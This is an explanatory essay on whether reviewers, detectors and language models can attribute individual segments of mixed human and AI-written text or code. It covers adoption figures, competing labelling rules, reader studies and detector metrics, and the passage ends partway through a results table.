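# Can reviewers tell which parts of mixed human and AI work came from the model?

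## How mixed work is made and why its reviewers ask who wrote what

Mixed work is a document or code file in which a person wrote some parts and a language model wrote or edited others. A language model is software trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which also enables it to write. Reviewers of mixed work, such as programmers checking a colleague's code or editors checking a manuscript, sometimes need to know who wrote a particular sentence or line. Segment-level attribution means answering that question separately for each segment, which may be a word, a sentence, a line or a run of consecutive lines. This is a different and harder task than recognising a text that a model wrote from start to finish.

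### How a person and a model come to share a work

In the simplest case, a person writes an opening and the model continues it, so the text has a single boundary, the point where the author changes. A model can also fill a gap, using the text on both sides. Programmers know this as code completion. The editor proposes the next few lines, and the programmer accepts them with a keystroke and keeps typing. Each accepted proposal can add two boundaries, so an afternoon's work may leave dozens in one file. *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, 2026) used both continuation and gap-filling to produce training files for a detector, which is software that scores text or code for signs of model authorship.

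In polishing, by contrast, a person drafts the whole text and a model revises it. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *MixDetect* that the revision can range from grammar fixes to substantial rewriting. The model's words are mixed in with the person's, often at several points in a sentence, and there may be no clear boundary between them.

Coding agents are programs in which a model reads files, runs commands and edits code on its own. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and Matricon, 2026) contrasts them with older completion tools because an agent can start from a task description and produce a complete pull request, the set of proposed changes that a programmer submits to a project for review. A person then asks for changes, cuts code or fixes it by hand.

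*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected records of almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had installed a tool that logs, line by line, whether the person or the agent wrote the code they committed (saved to the project's history). In 41% of sessions the agent wrote practically all the code. In 25% the person wrote all of it and used the agent for other tasks, such as explaining existing code. Both wrote code in the remaining 34%. These developers are early adopters who agreed to public logging, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The session figures probably also understate how mixed the files are, since a file that a person wrote alone in one session becomes mixed when an agent extends it in the next.

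In these sessions, 59% of the code that agents produced reached a commit. Agents rewrote about 8%, and people declined to commit about 30%, which leaves roughly 3% that people overwrote by hand. So people influence agent-written code largely by deleting it, and deleted lines leave nothing in the finished file to attribute.

### How much of it there is

For code, the broadest survey is JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. On average, they attributed about 47% of it to agents alone, 38% to themselves with some AI assistance and 27% to themselves without any. The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents picked a range for each category and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.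 The 38% is awkward to attribute because "some assistance" can mean one accepted completion or a thorough rewrite.

Other counts point the same way, though they measure different things:

- More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, began with an agent's first draft in September 2026, against 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).
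- Google (2026) put the share of its new code that AI generates and engineers then approve at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn.
- Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, found traces of coding agents in 72–76% of recently created projects, and in only 26–33% of older ones. They looked for configuration files and for agents that a commit names as author or co-author, and they saw strong signs that some use escapes this method.

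Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages and estimated that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text that a model had generated or edited. The share had grown by about eight percentage points a year since the start of 2025. It was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on peripheral small business and personal sites. These figures do not distinguish pages where a model tidied one paragraph from pages with no human author.

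### What reviewers want to know

A reviewer with limited time may want to read the model's lines more closely than the rest. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, code introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per committed line when the agent wrote nearly everything as when people wrote the code themselves. (Developers who hand over all the writing may also check less, so the model may not be the only cause.) Reviewers are also short of time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools, reports that after agents arrived, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes went back for revision. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026), an analysis of online discussions, describes a team with six reviewers that was getting 30 pull requests a day. If such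 a team could reliably tell which lines a model wrote, it would know where to look first. That is presumably part of the risk management that *HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026) lists among a company's reasons for wanting this information.

An editor may want to check an author's disclosure of AI use against the text. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a detector flagged 195 of 7,251 medical articles as containing AI-generated text, but only six of those disclosed AI use. Another nine articles disclosed AI use, but the detector did not flag them. Some of the flagged articles without a disclosure may be false alarms, and some of the nine may have used a model so lightly that little of its wording remained. A verdict on the whole article cannot distinguish these cases from undisclosed AI use or AI text that the detector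 missed.

After a failure, an organisation may want to know who or what wrote the faulty lines. The developers in Baltes and colleagues' material widely endorsed the norm that whoever submits code answers for it, whatever tool produced it. Under that norm, attribution does not affect who is responsible, though it can still help explain how the fault got in. If the submitter denies having used a model, attributing the code to one becomes an accusation. One reviewer described being in that position, with a strong suspicion and no proof.

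Evidence that is good enough for the first of these tasks may be far too weak for the others. *Agent or Human?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for commits that no longer carry an agent's signature: a detector's score can help decide which commits to review first, but only disclosure identifies the ones an agent wrote.

### Why a verdict on the whole leaves the parts open

Two invented works make the difficulty concrete.

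One example of mixed work is a 200-line file that reads payment records and prints monthly totals. A programmer wrote 160 of the lines, and a model wrote the other 40 through code completion. The model's lines are scattered through the file in twelve runs of two to five lines each, such as a loop or some error handling. A colleague who has to approve the file wants to read those 40 lines with particular care. If a detector labels the file "human", the colleague gets no warning about them. An "AI" label would be wrong for the other 160 lines. "Mixed" and "20% AI" would both be correct, but neither label shows which lines the model wrote.

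The other is a ten-paragraph report that an analyst drafted in full and then asked a model to make clearer. The model corrected punctuation and changed a few words in six paragraphs, rephrased most of the sentences in three, and completely rewrote one, adding a claim that was not in the draft. Which sentences count as the model's depends on how one defines authorship. Under any definition, a reader worried about unsupported claims needs to find the added one, and a label for the whole report doesn't show where it is.

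A finer score does not remove the problem, and Bao and colleagues give the arithmetic. They describe the total amount of AI editing in a text as

$$S = Q \times M$$

where $Q$ is the share of words that the editing affected and $M$ is how much, on average, it changed those words, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a model lightly alters 80% of the words in a report, with an average change of 0.25. Then $S$ is 0.2. Now suppose it alters only 25% of the words, but with an average change of 0.8. $S$ is again 0.2. The first report has had a proofread; in the second, the model may have replaced two or three paragraphs outright.

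Much of the research on detection has dealt with whole texts. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024), a survey of the field, orders its problems by difficulty and puts text that people and models wrote together at the hard end. Even that problem, as the survey defines it, ends in one label per text: human, model or a combination. Patterson and colleagues describe a similar limitation in existing code benchmarks, which tended to assume that a snippet was all human or all AI. They built their own benchmark from files in which human and AI code alternate.

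### Tokens and their probabilities

Language models handle text in small pieces called tokens. A token may be a short word, part of a longer word, a punctuation mark or, in code, a bracket or a stretch of spaces. To write, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. After "Thank you for your", it might give "help" a probability of 0.3, "patience" 0.2 and "umbrella" close to zero. It then picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

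The same calculation works on existing text, where a model can assign a probability to each token given the ones before it. If three tokens in a row had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the model gave that sequence a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.01. Many detectors start from numbers like these, on the reasoning that a model will tend to assign high probabilities to text written by a similar model. Others are classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Visokay and colleagues used one of each kind. The probability approach is weak on small segments because a stock phrase or a line of code that returns a result is highly probable whoever wrote it.

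### Measuring how often a detector is right

To test a detector, researchers need ground-truth labels that record who wrote each segment. For example, a model might write 10 lines of a 50-line file and a person the other 40. If a detector flags 12 lines as the model's, the labels might show that the model wrote eight of them and the person wrote four.

The false-positive rate is the share of human-written segments that the detector wrongly flags, here 4 of 40, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged segments that really are the model's: 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of the model's segments that the detector catches, 8 of 10, or 80%. A detector can buy recall by flagging nearly everything, or precision by flagging only the most blatant cases, so researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low:

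$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80}{0.67 + 0.80} \approx 0.73$$

Some papers also compute F1 with the human lines as the target, which gives 0.92 here. They then average the two scores to get the macro F1, about 0.83. This looks better than 0.73 mainly because human lines are plentiful and easy to label correctly.

Precision also depends on how much of the work the model wrote. If the same detector, with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, checks 500 lines of which the model wrote 10, it again catches 8 of them but also flags 49 of the person's lines, and precision falls to 14%. This is manageable for someone who only needs a total. Visokay and colleagues estimated their detectors' false-positive rate on web pages from before 2022, when hardly any could have contained model-written text, and corrected the overall share accordingly. Reviewers can't correct a single file this way,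 because they would know roughly how many flags to drop but not which ones.

AUROC, the last of the common measures, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI segment higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It is calculated from the raw scores, before anyone sets a cutoff for flagging a segment. Say two AI lines score 0.9 and 0.4, and three human lines score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The AI line scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Bao and colleagues' detector reached 0.885 on single words, which means it ranked a word that a model had edited above one it had left alone about 88% of the time. That is well above chance, but reviewers aren't given pairs in which one word is known to be edited. They have to set a cutoff and accept the false positives above it, and two detectors with the same AUROC can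 produce quite different numbers of false positives.

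## What it means for a part to have come from the model

All of these measures compare a detector's output with ground-truth labels, and whoever makes the labels has to decide what counts as the model's. "The model wrote this line" can mean at least four things:

- The model produced the exact characters, as when a programmer accepts a code completion.
- The model chose the wording of a person's idea, as when the analyst asked for a clearer version of a sentence.
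- The model supplied an idea that a person then put into words. A student might ask a model for three arguments against a policy, close the window and write the essay alone.
- The model made the last change to the line, whoever wrote it originally.

If a model generates a paragraph from only a title and nobody edits it afterward, all four are true. In mixed work, often only some of them are true.

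### Four hard cases

| Case | Characters | Wording | Idea | Last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person retypes a model's paragraph | Person typed them, model composed them | Model | Model | Person |
| A model deletes a caveat | Person | Person | Person, but the claim is now stronger | Model |
| A model completes a line that any programmer would have written | Model | Convention | Usually the person | Model |
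| A model replaces three words in a person's sentence | Model for three words | Mostly the person | Person, unless the new words alter the claim | Model |

If a person retypes a paragraph that a model wrote, the result looks the same as a pasted copy, so no reader or detector could tell them apart. A keystroke log would show the person typing it. Most reviewers would probably still say that the model wrote it, which suggests that they care about who composed the words, not who typed them. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, faced a similar problem when they recorded 99 people writing with and without a model in a special editor. They discarded any text into which a participant had pasted more than 60 characters from elsewhere, since the pasted passage might be unrecorded AI text. A participant who retyped a passage from another window would have passed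 that check, and the passage would have been recorded as human-written.

A model's deletions are also hard to label, because a label has to attach to some segment of text and the deleted segment is gone. Suppose a person's draft reads "The treatment reduced pain in most patients, although the trial had only 40 participants", and the model cuts everything after the comma. The person wrote every remaining word, but the model's cut made the claim stronger.

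When the model produces a routine line such as `return total`, a reviewer learns almost nothing from knowing that it did. Such a line would count as human under the "membership-based" definition that Dycke and colleagues describe, which treats a passage as human if its word sequences occur in a reference collection of human writing, whoever actually wrote it. Their own test used two-word sequences. This definition takes care of stock phrases, but it changes the question from who wrote the passage to whether it resembles what people write.

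For the three replaced words, take a sentence of 20 words: "The committee looked at the budget in March and found that most of the money had gone on staff travel." The model changes "found" to "concluded", "money" to "funding" and "most" to "much". Labels for single words can record this exactly. A label for the sentence has to come down on one side, and Dycke and colleagues make the rule for doing so explicit. A segment counts as AI if

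$$\frac{\text{number of AI tokens}}{\text{number of all tokens}} \geq \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that someone has to pick. Treating each word as a token, the ratio here is 3/20, or 0.15. The sentence is the model's if $\tau$ is 0.1 and the person's if $\tau$ is 0.5. Neither threshold reflects the fact that two of the replacements are matters of style while "much" for "most" weakens the finding.

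### Content and expression

Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Content and Expression*, separate two of the four meanings. They ask who supplied a text's content and, independently, who supplied its expression, meaning its wording and style. HART, the set of labelled test texts that they built on this scheme, covers all four combinations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D2C-Routing*, a detector trained on HART's texts, give the combinations two-letter codes, with content first and expression second:

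- HH is a text that a person wrote without help.
- HA is a person's draft that a model polished or reorganised. Most of the analyst's report belongs here.
- AH is a model's text, reworked to sound human.
- AA is a model's text as generated. The claim that the model added to the analyst's report is a small piece of AA inside an HA document.

As Chen and colleagues point out, a single score for how AI-like a text is could put HA and AH in the same middle range, although the two have opposite origins on both counts.

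The HART paper matches the combinations to different rules. A detector should flag everything except HH if a teacher forbids any AI help. It should flag AH and AA, but not polished human drafts, if the concern is fabricated or misleading content. It should flag only AA if AI content is acceptable and only the reader's experience matters. A detector's measured performance depends heavily on which of these it is tested on. A plain probability score of the kind described earlier had an AUROC of 0.80 at picking out AA texts, but only 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, at picking out AI content. This makes sense if the score mostly responds to wording, because polishing makes a person's text more predictable and humanising makes a model's text less so.

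The scheme's weakness is the H in AH. Bao and colleagues used human editors to make some of these texts, but for others they used commercial rewriting tools or prompted a model to vary the wording or imitate a human sample. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), which tests another detector on HART, therefore reads the H as "humanized" and notes that a model, a tool or a person may have done the revising. So in some texts with "human" expression, no person chose any of the words. This may be part of the reason Chen and colleagues found AH and AA the hardest pair to tell apart.

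In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) present RACE, a detector that distinguishes a text's creator, who sets out its basic elements and logical flow, from its editor, who controls the wording. This distinction is useful only if something of the creator survives editing. To test this, they broke the HART texts into clauses and counted how often one clause elaborated on another, contrasted with it, gave its cause and so on. They then compared the proportions of these relations between texts, with a score of 1 meaning identical proportions. Human drafts averaged 0.92 against their polished versions and 0.84 against model-generated texts. Generated texts averaged 0.95 against their humanised versions. On average, the original author's organisation seems to persist. But the standard deviations range from 0.07 to 0.12, about as large as the differences between the averages,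 so one could not tell from this measure alone who created a particular text.

The two schemes also differ on reorganised text. Bao and colleagues had models restructure some of the human drafts to improve their logical flow, and counted the resulting texts as human content in AI expression. Li and colleagues treat logical flow as the creator's work, so under their scheme a model that reorders an argument should be at least part creator. Yet they trained RACE on HART's labels, which give those texts a human creator.

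Both schemes label whole texts, and it isn't obvious how to apply them to sentences. If a model moves a paragraph from the end of a report to the beginning, it may change the argument without changing any sentence. Bao and colleagues concede that their levels are hard to define when a person and a model take turns. In the texts that Dycke and colleagues recorded, authorship switched 23 times on average in about 460 words, roughly once every 19 words. At that rate, many sentences will have two authors.

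### One file, three sets of labels

Researchers who build benchmarks have to label every segment, so they settle these cases with rules, which differ between teams.

For their code benchmark, Patterson and colleagues had models rewrite parts of human files and then compared each new file with the original. Lines that also appeared in the original count as human, and new lines count as AI. Xu instead uses a record of which characters the model wrote and counts a whole line as AI if it contains even one of them.

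Suppose a programmer wrote a six-line function and asked a model to improve everything below the first line. The model reproduced three of the five lines exactly, dropped a condition, `and p.amount > 0`, from the fourth line of the function, and added rounding to the fifth. The middle columns of this table show the labels under each rule. The last column shows the labels under Xu's rule if the model had instead made the same two changes as small edits in place, without rewriting the other lines.

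| Finished line | Comparison with the original | Any model character, lines rewritten | Any model character, edited in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| `def monthly_total(payments, month):` | Human | Human | Human |
| `total = 0` | Human | AI | Human |
| `for p in payments:` | Human | AI | Human |
| `if p.month == month:` | AI | AI | Human |
| `total += round(p.amount, 2)` | AI | AI | AI |
| `return total` | Human | AI | Human |
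| AI lines | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The finished function is identical in every column. A detector that flagged the fourth and fifth lines would have perfect precision and recall against the first set of labels. Against the second, its recall would be 40%. Against the third, its precision would be 50%. The shortened condition is the deletion problem again: it contains no character from the model, so in the last column it is human, even though the function now adds up refunds along with payments. (In Xu's own training files the model's passages always cover whole lines, so the rule never had to decide a partly edited one.)

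Routine lines cause problems under either rule. When a model regenerates a person's line exactly, the line counts as human by comparison with the original. Xu's rule labels it AI, so the same text can appear in the data with both labels, and a detector that sees only the text cannot label both copies correctly. Xu lists this as known label noise.

The measured share of AI code also depends on the size of the segment. Xu also labels blocks of 8 or 16 lines, and counts a block as AI if any line in it is. In test files where a model had refactored human code in place (reorganised it without meaning to change what it does), 33% of the lines, 66% of the 8-line blocks and 76% of the 16-line blocks were AI. All of the files were AI, since any AI line makes a file AI. A figure quoted as "the share of AI code" without its unit could therefore be off by a factor of three.

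Benchmarks of prose have the same problem, often without a stated rule. Dycke and colleagues took two widely used collections of texts that models had revised or polished and identified which tokens in each came from the model. All of these texts are labelled "AI", but some contained no AI tokens, presumably because the model had returned the draft unchanged or only cut words from it. Only about two-thirds were more than half AI. The team then scored one simple detector on several collections while moving the threshold $\tau$ between 0.1 and 0.5. The detector's F1 changed by at least 0.07 on every collection and by as much as 0.8 on one.

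### Whether the question has an answer

If the same function can be said to have one, two or five AI lines, perhaps no amount of evidence could settle which parts came from the model. Las Vergnas (2026) comes close to this view in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*. He imagines one researcher who accepts a model's argument without examining it, and another who develops the same argument in a long dialogue with the model, testing each step. Both then ask the model to write it up and happen to get the same wording. Nothing in the text can show which of them did the thinking, even if reviewers divide it more finely or add more categories. A decision made in the dialogue, such as dropping a weak line of argument, may also shape the whole text without appearing in any one sentence.

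Las Vergnas builds on a framework developed with Christophe Jeunesse, which distinguishes using AI as a substitute for one's own work, as a support one controls, and as an amplifier that may exceed one's ability to check it. Because these different uses can produce the same words, Las Vergnas concludes that where a text came from is an obsolete basis for judging intellectual work.

Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, turn a similar thought into a bound. They compare two histories with the same recorded prompt and the same final document. In the first, the person thought of the claims and used a model only to improve the wording. In the second, the person pasted in a prompt that a model had written earlier, claims included. Let the person's contribution be $c$ in the first history and 0 in the second. A method that sees only the prompt and the document has to give the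 same estimate $f$ for both, so

$$\max(|f - c|,\ |f - 0|) \geq \frac{c}{2}$$

If $c$ is 0.6, the safest estimate is 0.3, which is wrong by 0.3 whichever history happened. A better model would not help, because it could learn only which history is more common, not which one happened. This is a worst case, and Amin and colleagues accept that estimates can be accurate on average when people work in stable and known ways.

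Both arguments are about a person's contribution, but segment-level attribution can address the narrower question of who chose the words. In the story of the two researchers, the answer is clearly the model both times. Las Vergnas accepts that a detector might identify machine-written segments, but objects to what people infer from them about the reasoning. Dycke and colleagues defend asking the narrower question. They define a text's genesis as its history, which covers whether each token's origin is human, AI or mixed, and which prompt lay behind it. They consider this an objective property of the text, and treat disagreement about which uses of AI are acceptable as a matter for policy.

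This reply seems right but incomplete. There is usually a definite fact about who chose a word, even when credit for the thinking is disputable. But someone still has to use the history to assign labels, and the retyped paragraph and the "mixed" category show that this takes some judgment. A definite fact can also be impossible to recover from the finished work. Under Xu's rule, the six-line function has either one AI line or five, depending on how the model made its changes, and the finished file is the same in both cases.

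### Which meaning a reviewer needs

A programmer deciding which lines to read most carefully wants to find the ones that no person has thought through. For this purpose, a completion that someone retyped should count as the model's, because the model composed it. The origin of a routine line hardly matters. Patterson and colleagues' comparison with the original suits this purpose fairly well, since a person had already written any line that the model merely reproduced. If the reviewer has the earlier version, the comparison also shows what the model deleted, which labels on the finished file can't show.

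An editor checking a disclosure needs to know whether the model contributed in a way the journal's policy covers. According to Li and colleagues, policies on academic writing often let authors polish a text with AI without disclosing it, but often prohibit humanising a model's text to get past a detector. Under such rules the editor has to know where the content came from, and evidence about wording would make permitted polishing look suspect. Dycke and colleagues tested a similar rule, which counted a model's sentence as human if the writer had only asked for help with language. Pangram, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged 60% of sentences under this rule, compared with 34% when any AI writing counted as the model's.

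For a reader worried about unsupported claims, the source of the idea matters most. The claim the model added to the analyst's report would still need checking even if the analyst had later rewritten it by hand. So would any sentence from which the model had removed a qualification.

To trace a fault, a reviewer needs to find the change that introduced it. The last change to the line is a reasonable place to start, and version-control software can usually look it up. But it may mislead, because someone could have renamed a variable on that line long after the fault appeared.

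Ownership and credit depend on more than the words in the finished text. Amin and colleagues report that the US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that providing prompts alone does not make someone the author of what a model produces. A person who claims to have done more than that needs evidence of what they decided and changed while producing the text. Labels showing where each word came from would not provide that evidence, even if they were all correct.

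## What readers can tell without tools

A reviewer without a detector or a record of how a work was made can only judge by reading it. Researchers have often tested how well people can identify whole texts written by AI, but rarely how well they can identify AI-written parts of a text. The largest experiment on parts used models that are long out of date.

### The Real or Fake Text game

*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) used a game to test whether people can find where a model takes over from a human writer. Each passage has ten sentences, and a person always wrote the first. A model takes over at a random point and writes the rest, except in about one passage in ten, which is entirely human. After the first sentence, the player sees the others one at a time and decides after each whether a person or a model wrote it. When the player answers "machine", the round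 ends and the game reveals who wrote each sentence. The player earns five points for picking the model's first sentence, one point fewer for each sentence after that, and nothing for stopping too early.

The players were about 240 students taking an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania in 2021. They read news, stories, recipes and presidential speeches. Some found they could collect points without reading by guessing the same late position every time. The team removed these repeated guesses and evened out the positions of the boundaries, which left 21,646 of the 42,165 guesses. The model-written sentences came from versions of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and from CTRL, a model of similar size.

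Players located the boundary exactly in 23.4% of rounds, compared with 10% for random guessing. In rounds where the model took over, they stopped at one of its sentences 72.3% of the time. These figures imply that in at least 40% of all rounds they stopped late, after mistaking at least one of the model's sentences for human writing. The scoring encouraged this because it penalized stopping late less than stopping early. Still, a reviewer who noticed the change that late would attribute the model's first sentences to the person.

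Players made some errors that had nothing to do with how well the models wrote. In control rounds, the passage switched to an unrelated news article instead of a model's continuation. The team expected these rounds to be trivial, but players averaged only 2.75 points out of 5. They averaged 2.08 over the whole experiment, and random guessing would have earned 1.31.

Skill varied widely. One group of students received course credit for half an hour of play regardless of score, and they did not improve with practice. Another group received credit in proportion to their points and a detailed guide to the errors models make. Their scores rose as they played (a correlation of 0.42 between rounds played and score). Because this group had both the incentive and the guide, it is unclear how much each contributed, but in the exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a player's score.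 Scores did not depend on whether players said they knew GPT-2 and GPT-3 well.

Text from larger models was harder to detect. On stories, players averaged 2.26 points against the smallest GPT-2 and 1.65 against the largest. Scores did not differ significantly between the largest GPT-2 and GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger and was tested in a further round. The team suspects that the format explains this, because players see one sentence at a time and so have little context. Ordinary readers have the whole text, which should help them, but unlike the players, they don't know that there is exactly one boundary or that it falls between two sentences.

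### Readers who know how models write

Some readers now do far better than those students when judging whole articles. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge 300 English non-fiction articles in five batches of 60. Half came from American newspapers and magazines. The other half were written by 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro), each with the same title and subtitle as one of the published articles.

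Four of the readers either did not use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. On the first batch, they flagged 57% of the models' articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five others, who regularly used models for writing and editing, flagged 93% of the models' articles and 3–4% of the human ones.

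These five then read all the batches, and their majority vote was wrong about one of 300 articles, an o1-pro text they took for human. The vote stayed accurate even when o1-pro was told to avoid the clues the readers had listed. However, the team recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of the first reader who did well, so their results show what is possible more than what to expect of a typical reviewer.

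A typical reviewer also works alone, whereas the group of five could outvote one member's mistake. One of the five caught only 5 of the 30 ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the 30 that avoided the clues, mostly because that person took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Another, who had never used Claude, missed 6 of the 30 Claude articles and wrongly flagged 9 of the 30 human ones in that batch.

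Skilled readers also did well above chance in other studies of whole texts. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), expert readers were right 87.6% of the time on about 9,000 examples in nine languages. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one informed reader judged 120 introductions to research articles, half of them by Claude, and got 108 right, mistaking six of Claude's for human work and six human ones for Claude's. The reader caught all 30 introductions that Claude wrote when told to follow a standard scheme for how introductions argue, compared with 24 of the 30 it wrote from a basic prompt.

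Some of this success may depend on people not trying to hide their use of AI. Two raters in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) looked for model-written answers to a survey, and automatic checks also flagged 80% of the respondents the raters suspected. The paper attributes the raters' success mostly to respondents not using evasive tactics, and says it is likely to be temporary.

### From the article to the passage

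Readers who can recognise an article written by a model may still be unable to pick out a paragraph the model wrote in someone else's article. Readers in Russell and colleagues' study highlighted the words they used as clues. But each article had a single author, so there was no boundary between human and AI text to find, and the highlights could not be scored as judgements about who wrote which part.

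Several of their clues also need a whole article. One reader noticed that the models kept reusing first names. Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. Another reader checked whether the quotations sounded natural, and readers remarked on experts who all spoke alike. Vaguely optimistic conclusions were another clue. If a model wrote only the sixth paragraph of a person's article, that paragraph may contain no name, no second quotation to compare and no conclusion.

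The closest test with mixed text is *Frankentext* (2025), in which a model stitched fragments of human writing into stories. On average, human readers judged 56% of the stories likely to be AI-written. The detector Pangram marked 33% as mixed or AI-generated, while Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT marked none. The readers commented on abrupt changes of tone and awkward punctuation, as one would expect where fragments are joined. But the percentages are for whole stories, and a change of tone can reveal a join without showing which side the model wrote.

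No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how accurately unaided readers mark the model's sentences in mixed text. Some readers have tried with the help of passages highlighted by a detector called DAMASHA. The only substantial figure for readers locating a model's text is therefore still the 23.4% from the GPT-2 era. It can't be used as an upper or lower bound for current models, because the models write much better but some readers have had years of practice.

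### Programmers judging code

The controlled tests of programmers are also old. In April 2023, Xu, Ni and colleagues collected judgments from 44 developers with three to five years' experience for *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024). Each developer saw 20 functions with the comments removed, ten written by ChatGPT and ten from real projects on GitHub. Accuracy was 50% for Python and 49.75% for Java. Overall, the developers answered "human" for 59% of ChatGPT's functions and 58% of the human ones, so their answers were practically unrelated to who wrote the code.

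A classifier that Xu and colleagues trained on the same collection correctly classified 97% of Python functions with the comments removed, so the functions did contain usable evidence. The developers either couldn't see that evidence or couldn't weigh it properly.

Teachers did better with students' work. In *Student Mastery or AI Deception?* (2023), instructors and teaching assistants judged 32 programs from introductory courses, with an average recall of 69% and precision of 75%. Results varied a lot between individuals, and more experienced staff did better. One likely reason for the teachers' better results is that they know how beginners write. The paper mentions the professional style and consistency of AI solutions, which would stand out among student programs but not in a professional project. At 75% precision, a quarter of the flagged programs would be students' own work, and the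 paper describes the risk of false accusations as too high for widespread use.

The developers whose posts Baltes and colleagues analysed sound far more confident. One calls an emoji in a code comment "a guarantee". Others mention a verbose style, stray Unicode characters and comments that narrate the code step by step. Another says five minutes is enough to tell that a model wrote nearly all of a pull request of one or two thousand lines. Nobody checked these judgments against ground truth, and people seldom learn of the model-written code they missed.

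These claims could be true despite the result for single functions. Emojis and step-by-step narration appear in comments, which Xu and colleagues had removed, and a thousand lines give a reviewer far more evidence than one function. Neither difference helps much with a mixed file, where the model may have written only three lines, with no comments. The developers' experience also helps explain why a suspicion is so hard to prove. Someone who recognises the overall feel of a pull request has no particular line to point to, and a submitter can delete the emojis before review.

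### Which cues hold up

Readers name many cues, and some are simply wrong. Others are right about the average text or function but unreliable for a particular one.

Two more studies help check the cues for code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared developers' code with code from three models and found the models' code simpler and more repetitive, with more unused constructs and leftover debugging code. In *ChatGPT Code Detection* (2024), classifiers told human and AI code apart almost as accurately after both had been run through the same automatic formatter.

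| Cue | How it held up |
|---|---|
| Contradictions and lapses of common sense suggest a model | Among the most reliable cues for GPT-2. Factual accuracy mattered little to Russell and colleagues' readers. |
| Bad grammar suggests a model | The least reliable cue for GPT-2. Skilled readers now treat small errors as a sign of a person. |
| Unusual words or a neutral tone suggest a model | Misled inexperienced readers. |
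| Favourite words of models, such as "testament" and "crucial" | Vocabulary was the skilled readers' most common type of clue, but it also figured in 31% of the explanations for their false positives. |
| Contractions and slang suggest a person | Led one skilled reader to miss nearly all of o1-pro's articles. |
| Long, descriptive names in code suggest a model | True on average: ChatGPT's Python function names had 17.6 characters, against 13.6 for people's. |
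| Simple code suggests a model | True on average, according to both Xu and colleagues and Cotroneo and colleagues. |
| Tidy layout suggests a model | Layout contributed little to classifiers' accuracy. |
| Emojis and step-by-step comments suggest a model | Developers report them, but without accuracy figures. |

The developers in Xu and colleagues' test knew about several of the real differences between ChatGPT's code and human code. Some mentioned long variable names, and others said that ChatGPT's functions performed simpler operations. They still scored 50%, presumably because many people also write short functions with descriptive names. A reviewer looking at a single line has even less evidence, since the line may not name anything.

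Cues also become less useful as models change. In the GPT-2 experiment, players who suspected a sentence because of its grammar earned 1.78 points on average, compared with about 2.5 when they cited common sense, irrelevance or a contradiction. For example, a generated recipe might call for cream that was not among the ingredients. Such mistakes are less help in spotting a newer model that seldom makes them. The words that models overuse change too, and the reader who struggled with Claude relied heavily on typical AI words without knowing which ones Claude overused.

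### Asking a language model

A reviewer could also paste the work into a chatbot and ask which parts a model wrote. Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*. They took human-written essays, government reports, news articles and scientific abstracts, and had models rewrite a growing share of the sentences in eight steps, from 15% to all of them. They then gave each version, with its sentences numbered, to three models and asked them to label every sentence.

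The table shows the percentage of sentences that each model labelled as AI. The first figure in each cell is for the unedited human texts, where every such label is a false positive. The second is for the final versions, where a model had rewritten every sentence, so the correct figure is 100%.

| Model asked | Essays | Reports | News | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3 / 38 | 2.4 / 15 | 0.1 / 20 | 1.4 / 23 |
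| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9 / 43 | 0.2 / 23 | 0.2 / 26 | 13.9 / 45 |
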